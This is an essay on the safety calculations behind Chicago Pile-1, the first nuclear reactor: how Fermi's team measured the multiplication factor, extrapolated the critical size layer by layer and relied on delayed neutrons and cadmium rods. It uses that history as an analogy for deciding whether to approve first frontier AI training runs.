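# Chicago Pile-1's safety calculations and what they imply for approving first frontier AI training runs

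## What was Chicago Pile-1, and why compare it with an AI training run?

Chicago Pile-1 was the first nuclear reactor. It was part of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb. The Italian physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built it in a squash court under the stands of Stagg Field, the University of Chicago's stadium. On 2 December 1942 they ran it for 28 minutes, reaching a power of about half a watt. Reactors were then called piles, and this one was a heap of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium inside.

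Nobody had operated such a machine before, and this one stood in a large city. Fermi persuaded Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago work, that his calculations ruled out a runaway, meaning a rise in power that the operators could not stop before it did damage. The official historians of the US Atomic Energy Commission still called the test a "gamble", and the U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* repeats the remark. People who worry about artificial intelligence now tell the story too, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI developers also start training runs that nobody has done before, relying on what they expect to happen.

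### Fission and the chain reaction

When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, it may split in two, a process called fission. Each fission releases about 200 million electron volts of energy, while burning releases a few electron volts per atom. Fission also frees a little over two neutrons on average, each of which can split another nucleus. If enough of them do, the result is a chain reaction.

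Most of the difficulty was in getting enough neutrons to cause fissions. The physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth wrote the US government's official account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), known as the Smyth Report. Its second chapter, *Statement Of The Problem*, lists four possible fates for a neutron: it escapes from the pile, uranium absorbs it without splitting, an impurity absorbs it, or it causes a fission. Only fission produces new neutrons, so the builders had to make the other fates rare.

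A chain reaction is hard to sustain in natural uranium because about 99.3 per cent of it is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons, and only 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which splits easily. Fission releases fast neutrons, but slow neutrons are the most likely to split uranium-235, and uranium-238 captures neutrons most readily at speeds in between. The solution is a moderator, a material of light atoms that slows neutrons through repeated collisions and absorbs few of them. Fermi and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard proposed graphite, a form of carbon that American industry already made by the hundreds of tons. They also proposed placing the uranium in lumps at regular intervals, in a lattice, instead of mixing it evenly through the graphite. A neutron then does much of its slowing down in the graphite, away from the uranium-238.

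Neutrons leak out through a pile's surface, while fissions happen throughout its volume. Doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies its surface by four and its volume by eight, so a bigger pile leaks a smaller share of its neutrons. If the lattice is good enough, there is some size at which neutron production just balances the losses.

Physicists summarize all of this with the multiplication factor, k, which is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation, for an infinitely large lattice. The effective multiplication factor is the same ratio for a real pile of finite size, and it is always lower because neutrons leak out. When it is exactly 1, the pile is critical, meaning the reaction just sustains itself. The excess multiplication is the amount by which this factor exceeds 1.

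Small differences in the effective factor around 1 matter a great deal. With a factor of 0.99, 1,000 neutrons fall to about 366 after 100 generations and to none after 1,000. With a factor of 1.01, they grow to about 2,700 after 100 generations and about 21 million after 1,000.

How fast the reaction grows also depends on how long each generation of neutrons lasts. A small share of fission neutrons, called delayed neutrons, come out up to about a minute after fission. As long as the reaction needs them to keep going, it can grow only slowly. With every absorber out, the Chicago pile had an effective multiplication factor of about 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled roughly once a minute. With a factor much further above 1, a pile becomes prompt critical, meaning it can sustain the reaction without the delayed neutrons. Its power then rises too fast for people to control.

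A pile below critical also produces neutrons. Uranium gives off a few spontaneously, and each starts a chain that eventually dies out. If the effective factor is f, one spontaneous neutron leads on average to a total of 1 + f + f² + … = 1/(1 − f) neutrons. That is 10 neutrons at a factor of 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. So the neutron count of a growing pile settles at higher levels as the pile nears the critical point, and at 1 the sum has no limit. Fermi's team watched for this pattern on 2 December. Each time they drew the last control rod out a little further, the pen on the recorder climbed and then levelled off, until the final pull, when it kept climbing.

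The control rods were strips of cadmium, a metal that strongly absorbs neutrons, except for one strip of boron steel, which does the same. Sliding a strip into the pile lowers the effective factor, and pulling it out raises it. Any one strip was enough to hold the Chicago pile below critical. In a 1952 newspaper article, reprinted in the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), Fermi compared a pile to a heap of rubbish that catches fire by itself, and the cadmium to a pipe of cold water running through the heap.

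### What went into the pile, and what it was for

Fermi's declassified wartime report, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), lists the pile's materials as 385.5 tons of graphite, most of it in some 40,000 machined bricks, and 46.5 tons of uranium metal and uranium oxide in 19,480 lumps. Only about six tons of that was metal, because hardly any pure uranium metal existed before the autumn of 1942. The builders put the metal and the purest graphite near the centre, where they helped the reaction most, and poorer material further out. A few parts per million of the wrong element could absorb the neutrons that the chain reaction needed, and Fermi thought that obtaining pure enough materials had probably been the greatest single difficulty of the whole development.

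The finished pile stood on a timber frame and was about six metres high and nearly eight across. The Smyth Report compared its shape, flattened at the top, to a door knob. It had no cooling system and no radiation shield.

Its builders wanted to know whether a chain reaction in natural uranium was possible, with a view to making a bomb rather than generating power. When uranium-238 captures a neutron, it turns in two steps into plutonium, which can serve as the explosive material of a bomb. Plutonium is a different chemical element from uranium, so chemists can hope to extract it. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically identical, which makes them harder to separate, and by 1940 nobody had separated isotopes on a large scale for any element except hydrogen. A running pile makes plutonium because only one of the neutrons freed by each fission has to continue the chain, and uranium-238 can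 absorb most of the rest. At half a watt, the Chicago pile made a negligible amount, but it could show that the process worked. The Nuclear Museum's *Chicago Pile-1* (2016) describes it as a model for large-scale production. The pile was also meant to convince some scientists and soldiers who still suspected that atomic energy was a pipe dream. Before it had run, the Manhattan Project was already negotiating with the chemical company DuPont over a plant at Hanford, in Washington State, that would use the same principle and cost 350 million dollars.

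The test came just under four years after the Danish physicist Niels Bohr brought word to the United States, in January 1939, that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had split uranium in Berlin. Within weeks two groups at Columbia University in New York, Szilard with Walter Zinn and Fermi with Herbert Anderson and H. B. Hanstein, set out to count the neutrons that fission releases. Their results that April showed that a chain reaction might be possible. Experiments with uranium and graphite lattices began at Columbia in July 1941, but the impure commercial oxide then available gave a multiplication factor of only about 0.87. Compton took over this part of the programme in December 1941 and early in 1942 moved the Columbia and Princeton groups to Chicago, to an organisation with the cover name Metallurgical Laboratory. In July 1942 a test lattice with purer oxide gave 1.007, the first value above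 1. General Leslie Groves of the US Army took command of the Manhattan Project in September, and Fermi's team built the pile in October and November. *The First Pile* (Allardice and Trapnell, 1946) describes the final hours, based on interviews with people who were there. The crew laid the last layer late on 1 December. The next morning an automatic safety rod with too low a trip setting slammed into the pile, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. The reaction became self-sustaining at about 3:25 in the afternoon, and Fermi had it stopped at 3:53.

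### What a frontier training run is

A frontier training run trains an AI model meant to match or exceed the most capable existing models. These general-purpose models write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out tasks with software tools. Each is a neural network, a very large formula with billions or more adjustable numbers. These numbers start out random, so the output is gibberish, and training automatically searches for numbers that produce better output.

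The first stage is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one in two, and 2.3 if it was one in ten. The average penalty over a large body of text is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. After each batch, the program shifts all the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. A large run repeats this for weeks or months on many thousands of chips. Abilities such as translation and programming develop during training because they help with prediction, without anyone writing them into the model.

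Further training follows pretraining, and much of it is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing software, and a person, a checking program or another model scores the attempt. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. In pretraining the model only predicts text, but in reinforcement learning it may also run code and use tools, usually inside a closed environment set up for the purpose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with a panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that gains in capability increasingly come from training after pretraining, although more computing power in pretraining still helps. Some gains come after training is finished, when the model uses more computing power to work through intermediate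 steps before it answers.

Throughout a run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at that point in training. Engineers can test a checkpoint before training continues, restart from it after a hardware failure, or return to it if the run goes wrong. When training ends, the developer tests the model, often uses it inside the company, and may then release it to the public. Someone has to decide whether to start the run, continue past each checkpoint, move from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and let people use the result, so no single moment is quite like the last pull on the control rod. The comparison with the pile mainly concerns the decisions to start and continue, since release is a separate decision with its own risks.

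### The common question

The pile and a frontier training run are both first-of-their-kind experiments, meaning tests of a system with no operating record. Fermi had smaller test lattices, and AI developers have earlier, smaller models, but the full-sized system may behave differently above some threshold. Whoever approves the experiment has to rely on a prediction that it will not end in disaster.

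The pile's threshold had an exact definition before anyone reached it, but AI has no agreed equivalent, and whether a sharp threshold exists at all is an open question. The changes people worry about include models that could give novices real help in making biological weapons, and dramatically faster progress if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, both of which Bengio and colleagues discuss.

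How far a prediction can justify such a trial depends on both evidence and authority. The evidence question is whether the people who decided knew, from what they had measured and calculated by then, that the risk was small. The outcome cannot settle this, because a reckless test can end well. The authority question is who was entitled to accept the risk on behalf of those who would have borne it. Fermi's figures could have been flawless without giving him or Compton the right to approve the test, and a body with that right could have relied on bad physics.

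According to *Statement Of The Problem*, the Chicago Pile-1 experiment had seemed in early planning to need an uninhabited site, in case the reaction got out of control. The project then ran it in secret in the middle of a city, so the neighbours could not have had a say. In AI, the company that wants to train a model usually also judges whether training it is safe. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These are a developer's own rules for which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. Most such measures were still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law.

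## What did Fermi's team measure and calculate before the pile became critical?

Fermi's team estimated in two ways when the Chicago pile would become critical. Before construction, they measured k in small piles and calculated how large the full-sized pile would have to be. During construction, they counted neutrons inside the growing pile and used the trend to calculate how many more layers it needed. The first method slightly overestimated the required size, so the pile would become critical earlier than predicted. The neutron counts revealed this error well before the pile became critical.

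Fermi's team measured k because they could not calculate it well from basic physics. The calculation required the exact probability that each uranium isotope, and the graphite, would absorb a neutron at every speed. Smyth explains in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* that they had only part of this information, so a direct experiment seemed better.

Fermi's team also ran small experiments because it lacked the materials for a full pile, so some of its care was not by choice. According to Smyth, building a full pile to the best available design at the start of 1942 would almost certainly have led to plutonium sooner, but there was not enough uranium and graphite for nearly nine months. The team built about thirty test piles while it waited.

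### The exponential pile

A test pile of this kind was a square column of graphite and uranium, far too small to become critical, with a source of neutrons near the bottom. Esposito and Pisanti (2008), in *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a Nuclear Pile*, credit Fermi with inventing it. Physicists used it to predict whether a large pile would work, much as AI developers now use small training runs to forecast the results of large ones.

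Neutrons spread upwards from the source, and their number falls with height. Some way above the source, it falls by the same factor over every further metre. This exponential decline gives the "exponential pile" its name.

Two things determine how steep the decline is. Neutrons leak out through the sides, so their number falls faster in a narrow column than in a wide one. The lattice also absorbs neutrons and produces new ones. If it produces as many as it absorbs, k is 1 and only leakage matters. If it produces more, the extra neutrons replace some of those that leak away, and the decline is gentler. Fermi could therefore calculate how fast the number would fall if k were 1, measure how fast it actually fell, and get k from the difference.

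For a column whose side is a, the relation is

k = 1 + M² × (2π²/a² − 1/b²).

Here b is the relaxation distance, the height over which the number of neutrons falls by a factor of e (about 2.72). The term 2π²/a² represents leakage through the sides. M² is the migration area, one-sixth of the average squared distance between where a neutron is produced and where it is absorbed. The team estimated M² from the density of the graphite and the proportion of neutrons that had fully slowed down.

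Pile 18 is one of the piles that Fermi's report describes in detail. Its lattice was 2.5 metres square and 3.1 metres high, with 15 layers containing lumps of uranium oxide alternating with 15 layers of plain graphite. About two grams of radium mixed with beryllium supplied the neutrons. The team placed small foils of indium, a metal that becomes radioactive when it absorbs neutrons, at three heights in the column, then measured each foil's radioactivity with a Geiger counter.

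The corrected counts were 34,161, 17,396 and 4,587 per minute at heights of four, six and ten lattice spacings (one spacing was 21 cm). The count fell by a factor of 7.4 over the 126 cm between the lowest foil and the highest. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, so b is about 63 cm. The team's own fit to all three points gave 62.74 cm.

The effective side of the column was 256.9 cm, slightly more than the physical side because the number of neutrons reaches zero just outside the surface. If k had been 1, the relaxation distance in a column that wide would have been 57.8 cm. The measured distance was about 5 cm longer, which gives a k of 1.032 for a migration area of 712 cm².

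The corrections were small, at most about 3 per cent for any foil. The team subtracted the counts from neutrons that the uranium emitted spontaneously. They also allowed for the column's finite height and the more complicated pattern of neutrons close to the source. They covered the top and sides with cadmium sheet to keep out slow neutrons bouncing back from the walls of the room.

Pile 27 was the same column with purer graphite, the National Carbon Company's AGOT brand. Its relaxation distance was 64.52 cm and its k was 1.039.

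Uranium metal was harder to test because there was not enough of it to fill a column. The team therefore took the design of pile 27, replaced four of the oxide layers with layers of metal lumps, and compared the neutron intensity below the replaced section with the intensity above it. Between two fixed positions, the intensity fell by a factor of 7.021 in the all-oxide column and 6.219 with the metal in place. From this difference, across 84 cm of metal lattice, the team calculated that a column made entirely of the metal lattice would have a relaxation distance of 71.1 cm. The main text of Fermi's report gives the resulting k as 1.067, and an appendix rounds it to 1.07. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020), a survey of wartime piles in six countries, gives about 1.09 for the same experiment, but that figure does not fit the measurements in Fermi's report.

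### How k rose from 0.87 to 1.067

The first lattice at Columbia was a graphite cube about eight feet on a side with seven tons of uranium oxide in iron containers. A somewhat larger successor gave the k of 0.87. Everyone agreed that purer materials and a better arrangement would raise k, but according to Smyth nobody could say with certainty that it would ever exceed 1.

Much of the gain came from removing things that absorbed neutrons. In a report of March 1942, which Reed summarizes, the group blamed the iron cans and the impurities in the oxide for a loss of a few per cent each. For the next pile, they heated the oxide to drive off moisture, then pressed it into solid cylinders, which needed no cans. They also enclosed the pile in an iron shell so they could pump out the air, since nitrogen absorbs neutrons. These changes brought k to 0.918. Purer oxide, which began arriving in May, gave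 a k of about 0.98.

Pile 9 reached the July value of 1.007 with oxide that the Mallinckrodt Chemical Works in St. Louis had purified with ether. Pile 10 reached 1.014 with a different oxide, uranium dioxide, which contains more uranium for its weight. Better graphite, denser uranium and a better-chosen lattice then raised the value to 1.039 for oxide and 1.067 for metal.

Compton had forecast most of this. On 1 July, before the result from pile 9 was known, he predicted that purified oxide and graphite would give a k between 1.04 and 1.05 with the air removed from the pile. The oxide lattice in AGOT graphite had a k of 1.039 with the air still in the pile.

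Smyth says that the group also checked its method by building piles with the same lattice in different sizes to see whether the calculated k came out the same, as it should if k describes an infinite lattice. Piles 10 and 11 were probably such a pair. Pile 11 had about twice the volume, and its k was 1.012, compared with 1.014 for Pile 10. This is good agreement for an experiment of this kind, but the gap of 0.002 is more than three times the finished pile's excess multiplication on 2 December.

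### From k to a critical size

Neutrons leak out of a real pile, so the k of its lattice has to be high enough to make up for the leakage. In a sphere of radius R, about M²π²/R² neutrons escape for every neutron that the lattice absorbs. The effective multiplication factor is therefore roughly k/(1 + M²π²/R²), and the sphere is critical when k − 1 equals M²π²/R². The critical radius is then R = π√(M²/(k − 1)).

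Applied to the lattices that the team had measured, the formula gives these sizes. The first row assumes a migration area of 700 cm².

| Lattice | k | Critical radius of a sphere made only of it |
|---|---|---|
| Oxide, July 1942 (pile 9) | 1.007 | 9.9 m |
| Oxide in Speer graphite (pile 18) | 1.032 | 4.7 m |
| Oxide in AGOT graphite (pile 27) | 1.039 | 4.1 m |
| Metal in AGOT graphite (pile 29) | 1.067 | 3.1 m |

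The July lattice could in principle sustain a chain reaction, but only in a sphere nearly 20 metres across, containing more than 6,000 tonnes of graphite. Raising k by a few hundredths made the pile small enough to fit in a squash court.

The team did not have enough of any single lattice, so they designed a mixture. They planned a sphere 26 feet (7.9 metres) in diameter, built in about 75 layers. The outermost foot would be mostly graphite without uranium, and they estimated that the space inside it would hold about 22,300 lattice cells.

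The team measured how strongly each batch of graphite absorbed neutrons, using a separate series of columns, to decide what went where in the pile. The poorest brands absorbed roughly 30 per cent more than ordinary AGOT. Position mattered because an absorber's effect on the chain reaction is proportional to the square of the number of neutrons around it. The uranium metal at the centre made up only about a tenth of the lumps, but Fermi later calculated that it had about 39 per cent of the weight in the pile's average k.

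At the design stage, everyone worried that the pile would fail to become critical. The team therefore made pessimistic assumptions about k and planned a bigger sphere than they expected to need. Smyth calls the design "deliberately generous". As a further precaution, they ordered an airtight bag of balloon cloth from Goodyear and built the pile inside it, so that they could pump out the air if k turned out too low.

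This caution was meant to ensure that the project succeeded, but it worked against safety, because a pile that is larger than necessary and made of better material than its designers assumed becomes critical earlier than they expect. A safety calculation would have started from the highest plausible k, not the lowest.

### Counting neutrons layer by layer

Once building began, the team relied on measurements rather than the design calculation. A neutron counter in a slot in the eleventh layer, a little over a metre above the floor, ran throughout construction with a recorder and an alarm attached. Each night the crew also left an indium foil as near as possible to the centre of the structure and measured its radioactivity in the morning. They needed no separate neutron source because the uranium emitted enough neutrons spontaneously.

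The foil's activity, A, rises as a pile grows and would become infinite at the critical point, which makes it awkward to extrapolate. Fermi instead used a quantity that falls to zero there.

If the lattice had a k of exactly 1, the activity at the centre of a sphere would grow in proportion to the square of its radius, because a bigger sphere contains more uranium and loses a smaller share of its neutrons. The squared radius divided by the activity, R²/A, would then be the same at every stage. If k is greater than 1, the activity grows faster, so R²/A falls as the pile grows and reaches zero when the pile becomes critical. The unfinished pile was a sphere with its top missing, so at each stage Fermi estimated graphically the flattened ellipsoid that best matched it and used an effective radius calculated from that ellipsoid.

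His report gives the following readings. The last column, calculated from the others, shows where a straight line through each row and the row above it reaches zero.

| Layers | Foil activity A (counts per minute) | Effective radius R (cm) | R²/A | Critical layer by straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 128 | 390 | – |
| 19 | 78 | 158 | 320 | 37 |
| 23 | 119 | 187 | 294 | 68 |
| 25 | 148 | 200 | 270 | 48 |
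| 29 | 221 | 225 | 229 | 51 |
| 33 | 345 | 248 | 178 | 47 |
| 36 | 470 | 265 | 149 | 51 |
| 41 | 850 | 288 | 98 | 51 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 308 | 70 | 55 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 317 | 52 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 332 | 25 | 55 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 344 | 9.5 | 56 |
| 57 | divergent | 356 | – | – |

The activity rose almost 300-fold from layer 15 to layer 54. The larger radius alone accounts for a factor of about 7, and the chain reaction accounts for the remaining factor of 41.

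The last extrapolation can be done by hand. Between layers 51 and 54, R²/A fell from 25 to 9.5, or about 5.2 per layer. At that rate it would reach zero in a little under two more layers, so the pile should become critical at about layer 56. Fermi drew a curve through all the points and got the same answer. The crew stopped at layer 57, about one layer past critical.

Most of the earlier straight lines reach zero too soon. At layer 36 the readings pointed to a critical point at about layer 51, and at layer 47 to about layer 53. Erring this way is safe, because a crew that expects the critical point at layer 51 will take its precautions five layers early. However, the line through layers 19 and 23 reaches zero only at layer 68. That was probably scatter in a single reading, because a line from layer 15 to layer 23 gives about 48. But someone with only the readings at layers 19 and 23 would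 have expected the critical point twelve layers too late.

The method may not err on the safe side in general. In this pile the curve flattened towards the end partly because the dome was closing, so the effective radius grew more slowly, from about 6 cm per layer around layer 27 to about 4 cm around layer 53. For a sphere that grows evenly, diffusion theory makes R²/A proportional to x² sin x/(x − sin x), where x is π times the radius divided by the critical radius. Plotted against the radius, that curve gets steeper instead. A straight line through readings at one-half and three-quarters of the critical radius would put the critical point about 6 per cent too far out, which is the dangerous direction. Fermi therefore got early warnings partly because of the shape of his pile and his choice to count in layers.

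The forecast improves as the critical point gets closer, provided somebody keeps measuring, and this is the protection that does carry over. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021) reanalyses experiments at Los Alamos in 1944 and 1945 in which physicists built up spheres of enriched uranium and extrapolated to the critical mass. Estimates from small spheres varied widely, but those from larger spheres came much closer to the modern value of about 46 kg. Laboratories that assemble nuclear material still use a similar procedure.

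From layer 51 onwards, the table supports a forecast of the critical point to within a layer or so, and one layer held several hundred bricks. The U.S. Department of Energy's account therefore overstates the precision when it claims that Fermi could predict the critical point "almost to the exact brick" days before the pile was finished. The account also says that measurements had pointed to a smaller critical size before the structure was half complete, which agrees with the readings up to layer 36.

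### What the cadmium was for

This kind of forecast only helps if nothing goes wrong between readings. According to Reed, workers normally added two layers per twelve-hour shift, with two shifts a day, so the pile could grow by four layers between one morning's foil reading and the next. Near the end, four layers were enough to take the pile past critical, and the reaction would then have started by itself.

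Well before the expected critical layer, Fermi's team put several cadmium strips into slots in the pile. The strips kept the effective multiplication factor down while the crew added layers. Once a day the team took the strips out, with precautions, to see how close the pile was to critical without them, and then put them back.

The daily check was the riskiest moment of the day, because removing the cadmium strips brought the pile as near to critical as its size allowed. The previous readings made this risk reasonable. For example, if Monday's trend put the critical point at layer 55 and the pile had 51 layers on Tuesday, the team could remove the strips and expect the neutron count to level off. Tuesday's reading would then support the next step, so the team never had to trust a forecast over more than a few layers.

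Wattenberg, who had worked on the pile as a young physicist, calls it a "quantitative experiment" in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* (1993), one in which Fermi decided on all the cautious steps and all the measurements. On the evening of 1 December, with the last layer in place, Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson took several more readings and were certain the pile would run once the rods came out. They had agreed beforehand not to try it without Fermi and the others, so they locked the rods and went home.

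### How far off the small piles were

Once the pile had run, Fermi could compare its actual critical size with the size implied by the small piles. The comparison uses (k − 1)/M², which equals π²/R² for a critical sphere. Fermi averaged the small-pile results for the different lattices, giving most weight to the lattices near the centre of the finished pile, and got 73.4 millionths per square centimetre. The finished pile, with an effective radius of 355 cm, gave 78.3 millionths.

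With a migration area of about 690 cm², that difference amounts to 0.0034 in k. Fermi concluded that the true values of k were probably 0.003 or 0.004 higher than the small exponential piles had given. The average k of the pile was about 1.054, whereas the small piles implied about 1.051.

By ordinary standards this is an excellent prediction. It corresponds to a critical radius of 367 cm instead of 355 cm, an error of 3 per cent. A mistake of only two-thirds of a centimetre in the relaxation distance, or about two centimetres in the effective width of the column, would shift k enough to produce this error.

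Most of the gap between 56 layers and 75 came from the generous design, and a smaller part came from the error in k. Smyth makes the surprise sound bigger by writing, accurately, that the pile became critical at only three-quarters of the height needed according to the most cautious estimates.

The error of 0.0034 in the predicted k was large compared with the margins that mattered for the pile's safety. It was five or six times the excess multiplication at which Fermi ran the pile on 2 December, which was 0.0006. It was also about half the share of delayed neutrons, roughly 0.0065 on modern figures. If the excess rises above that share, a pile becomes prompt critical and control becomes impossible. The team could not have used a calculation accurate to a third of a per cent to tell whether a given pile would be just below critical, just above it, or halfway to prompt critical.

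The second reason no advance calculation could have been exact is that the pile's contents changed during construction. Esposito and Pisanti quote a participant's recollection that news of a delivery of high-purity uranium metal forced a major design change after building had begun. As a result, the planned sphere ended up squashed, and a critical size calculated for the original plan would not have applied to the finished pile.

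### What a finished sphere might have done

Neither Fermi nor Smyth estimates how much it would have mattered if the team had trusted the design and built all 75 layers. The following estimate is only an illustration.

If the pile had been a complete sphere with a radius of 388 cm, the real pile's radius at its widest, with the same average k (1.054) and migration area (690 cm²), its leakage term, M²π²/R², would have been 0.0452. Its effective multiplication factor would have been 1.054/1.0452, or about 1.008. The excess over 1, about 0.008, is some fourteen times the real pile's excess and above the delayed-neutron share of 0.0065, so the sphere would have been prompt critical with all its absorbers out.

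The same calculation using the k implied by the small piles gives an excess of about 0.005, which is below 0.0065. A team that trusted its own measurements of k could therefore have concluded that even the complete sphere was controllable, and the error of 0.0034 would have been enough to make them wrong.

Some of the estimate's assumptions probably make it too high. It treats the sphere as uniform, although the missing upper part would have contained poorer material than the centre, which would have lowered the average k. A drop of only 0.002 in the average would bring the excess back below the delayed share. The estimate also ignores the places where the room's timber frame cut off the sides of the sphere, and it assumes that the air stayed in the pile. Pumping the air out, as the original plan allowed, would have raised k. The estimate is precise enough to show that the complete sphere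 would have been close to prompt critical, but not whether it would have been above or below that point.

It also describes a pile without cadmium, and the team did not intend to build one. But a single cadmium strip, which was enough for the real pile, might not have been enough for an excess of 0.008.

If the crew had relied on the calculation alone, they would have had no reason to stop at layer 57. The plan called for about 18 more layers, which at the normal pace would have meant four or five days of adding to a pile already past critical. Foil readings had shown by layer 36, some 20 layers before the critical point, that the pile would become critical sooner than planned. Because cadmium strips were in place, the team did not have to predict exactly when. Fermi describes putting them in as "a matter of precaution". That seems fairer than Smyth's remark that it was "fortunate" they were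 there, given how early the pile approached critical, because the strips were there in case the forecast was wrong.

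## How fast could the reaction have grown, and how bad could a runaway have been?

A pile that becomes critical sooner than expected is dangerous only if its power climbs faster than people can respond. Fermi's team had slightly underestimated k, and they could not test a full-sized pile above the critical point without running it. They relied on delayed neutrons to keep the climb slow.

### Delayed neutrons

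Nearly all fission neutrons come out at once. *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction* (Baker, Bistline and colleagues, 1945), a report from the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, puts the delay after fission at less than a millionth of a millionth of a second. However, a few kinds of fission fragment release a neutron only when they decay, a fraction of a second to a few minutes later.

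Earlier experiments had suggested that about 1 per cent of the neutrons were delayed. According to Smyth, the Chicago laboratory repeated the measurement in 1942 because control of the pile depended on it. Snell (1985), who worked in the laboratory's cyclotron group, lists it among the measurements that mattered in the early days of the chain reaction. The laboratory found that 1.0 ± 0.2 per cent of the neutrons were delayed by at least a hundredth of a second. Smyth adds that "about 0.7 per cent are delayed by as much as a minute". This makes sense only if it means "by up to a minute", because on modern figures only about 0.03 per cent are delayed by a minute or more.

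The modern total for uranium-235 is about 0.65 per cent, which is below the wartime error range. The error was on the unsafe side, because the team would have expected a pile to become prompt critical at an excess multiplication of about 0.01, when the true limit was nearer 0.0065.

### How long the power took to double

The rise time can be calculated from the excess multiplication, the share of neutrons that were delayed and their average delay. With every absorber out, the pile's effective multiplication factor was 1.0006. Subtracting the delayed neutrons' contribution of 0.0065 leaves about 0.9941 for prompt neutrons alone, so every chain of prompt neutrons died out. Each delayed neutron started a chain that totalled, on average, 1/(1 − 0.9941), or about 170 neutrons. Of those, 0.65 per cent were delayed, so each delayed neutron led to about 1.10 new delayed neutrons.

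The stock of neutrons still to come thus grew by about 10 per cent each time it turned over. The delay averages about 12.5 seconds, which is a decay rate of 0.08 per second. The growth rate was therefore about 0.10 × 0.08, or 0.008 per second, and the power rose by a factor of e (2.72) in about two minutes. In general, for a delayed share β, a decay rate λ and an excess x below β, the time is roughly

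T = (β − x)/(λx).

Without delayed neutrons, neutron generations in a graphite pile would have followed one another about every thousandth of a second. At a gain of 0.0006 per generation, the power would have grown by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 1.7 seconds. It would have risen from half a watt to a megawatt in under half a minute, instead of about half an hour.

Fermi gives two slightly different figures for the observed rise. He writes that the intensity doubled about every minute, which means an e-fold time of 87 seconds, but also that the e-fold time was about two minutes. A fuller calculation, which sorts the delayed neutrons into six groups by decay time, gives 111 seconds for an excess of 0.0006, so both figures are probably rounded. The calculation's agreement with Fermi's figures is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because he probably calculated the excess from the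 rise time.

Some histories give the share of delayed neutrons as 3 per cent. At the same excess, that share would have made the e-fold time about ten minutes, which nobody observed.

Near the critical point, the pile's power changed even more slowly. With one of the control strips a centimetre from its critical position, the e-fold time was about four hours. Operators could hold the power steady by hand, occasionally moving a strip a centimetre or two. They were mostly correcting for changes in atmospheric pressure, since denser air put more neutron-absorbing nitrogen into the pile.

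### What changes at prompt critical

The following table repeats the six-group calculation for larger values of the excess, with each neutron generation lasting one thousandth of a second. Its last column shows how much the power would grow in two seconds, about the time the pile's automatic safety rods took to go in.

| Excess multiplication | E-fold time | E-fold time without delayed neutrons | Growth in two seconds |
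|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 (the pile as built) | 111 s | 1.7 s | 2 per cent |
| 0.002 | 18 s | 0.5 s | 12 per cent |
| 0.004 | 4 s | 0.25 s | 1.7-fold |
| 0.0065 (prompt critical) | 0.8 s | 0.15 s | 11-fold |
| 0.008 | 0.4 s | 0.13 s | about 90-fold |
| 0.02 | 0.07 s | 0.05 s | hundreds of billions-fold |

In a graphite pile, power rises steadily faster as excess reactivity approaches the prompt critical limit of 0.0065, with no sudden jump at the limit itself. By that point, no person could react in time. Automatic rods could still have coped slightly beyond the limit, because a 90-fold rise from half a watt is only 45 watts, but at 0.02 they would have acted far too late.

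Small additions of material were enough to move a reactor down this table. *Neutronic Reactor* (Fermi, 1955), a patent Fermi shared with Szilard, describes the second pile, which the team built in 1943 largely from the parts of the first. That pile became critical just above its 50th layer. The builders then added layers of plain graphite, which reflected escaping neutrons back in. The doubling time was 33 seconds with 52 layers, 19 seconds with 53 and 12.5 seconds with 54. In a later reactor moderated by heavy water, raising the water level by 1.6 centimetres cut the doubling time from 38 seconds to 6.5.

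Smyth writes that a pile would be easy to control if its multiplication factor were only 1.01. By modern figures this is poor advice, because an excess of 0.01 is well past prompt critical and the power would grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) roughly every quarter of a second.

Physicists first made a system prompt critical on purpose in January 1945. Baker and colleagues dropped a slug of enriched uranium hydride through a hole in a larger assembly of the same material, making the assembly prompt critical for about a hundredth of a second. The number of neutrons grew by a factor of up to a trillion in that time. One burst warmed the material by more than 6 °C, most of it within three thousandths of a second. In another version, a burst made the uranium blocks swell and blister, and the assembly expanded so much that it could produce no more bursts. The team's worst case was that the slug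 would stick in the middle, which they expected to cause an inefficient explosion equal to a few ounces of high explosive. They worked about 40 feet away behind a five-foot wall.

That assembly was small and highly enriched, and its reaction could grow much faster than a graphite pile's, so its numbers do not apply to Chicago Pile-1. But it shows that a prompt critical system need not behave like a bomb, because heat and expansion can stop the reaction early.

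### How the team could stop the pile

The simplest way to stop the Chicago pile was to push in a cadmium strip by hand. The University of Chicago Magazine's *Manhattan's critical moment* reports ten of these manual rods. Fermi's report describes ten slots through the pile. Three held the control and safety rods and the rest were free for experiments, so the magazine's figure may be the number of slots.

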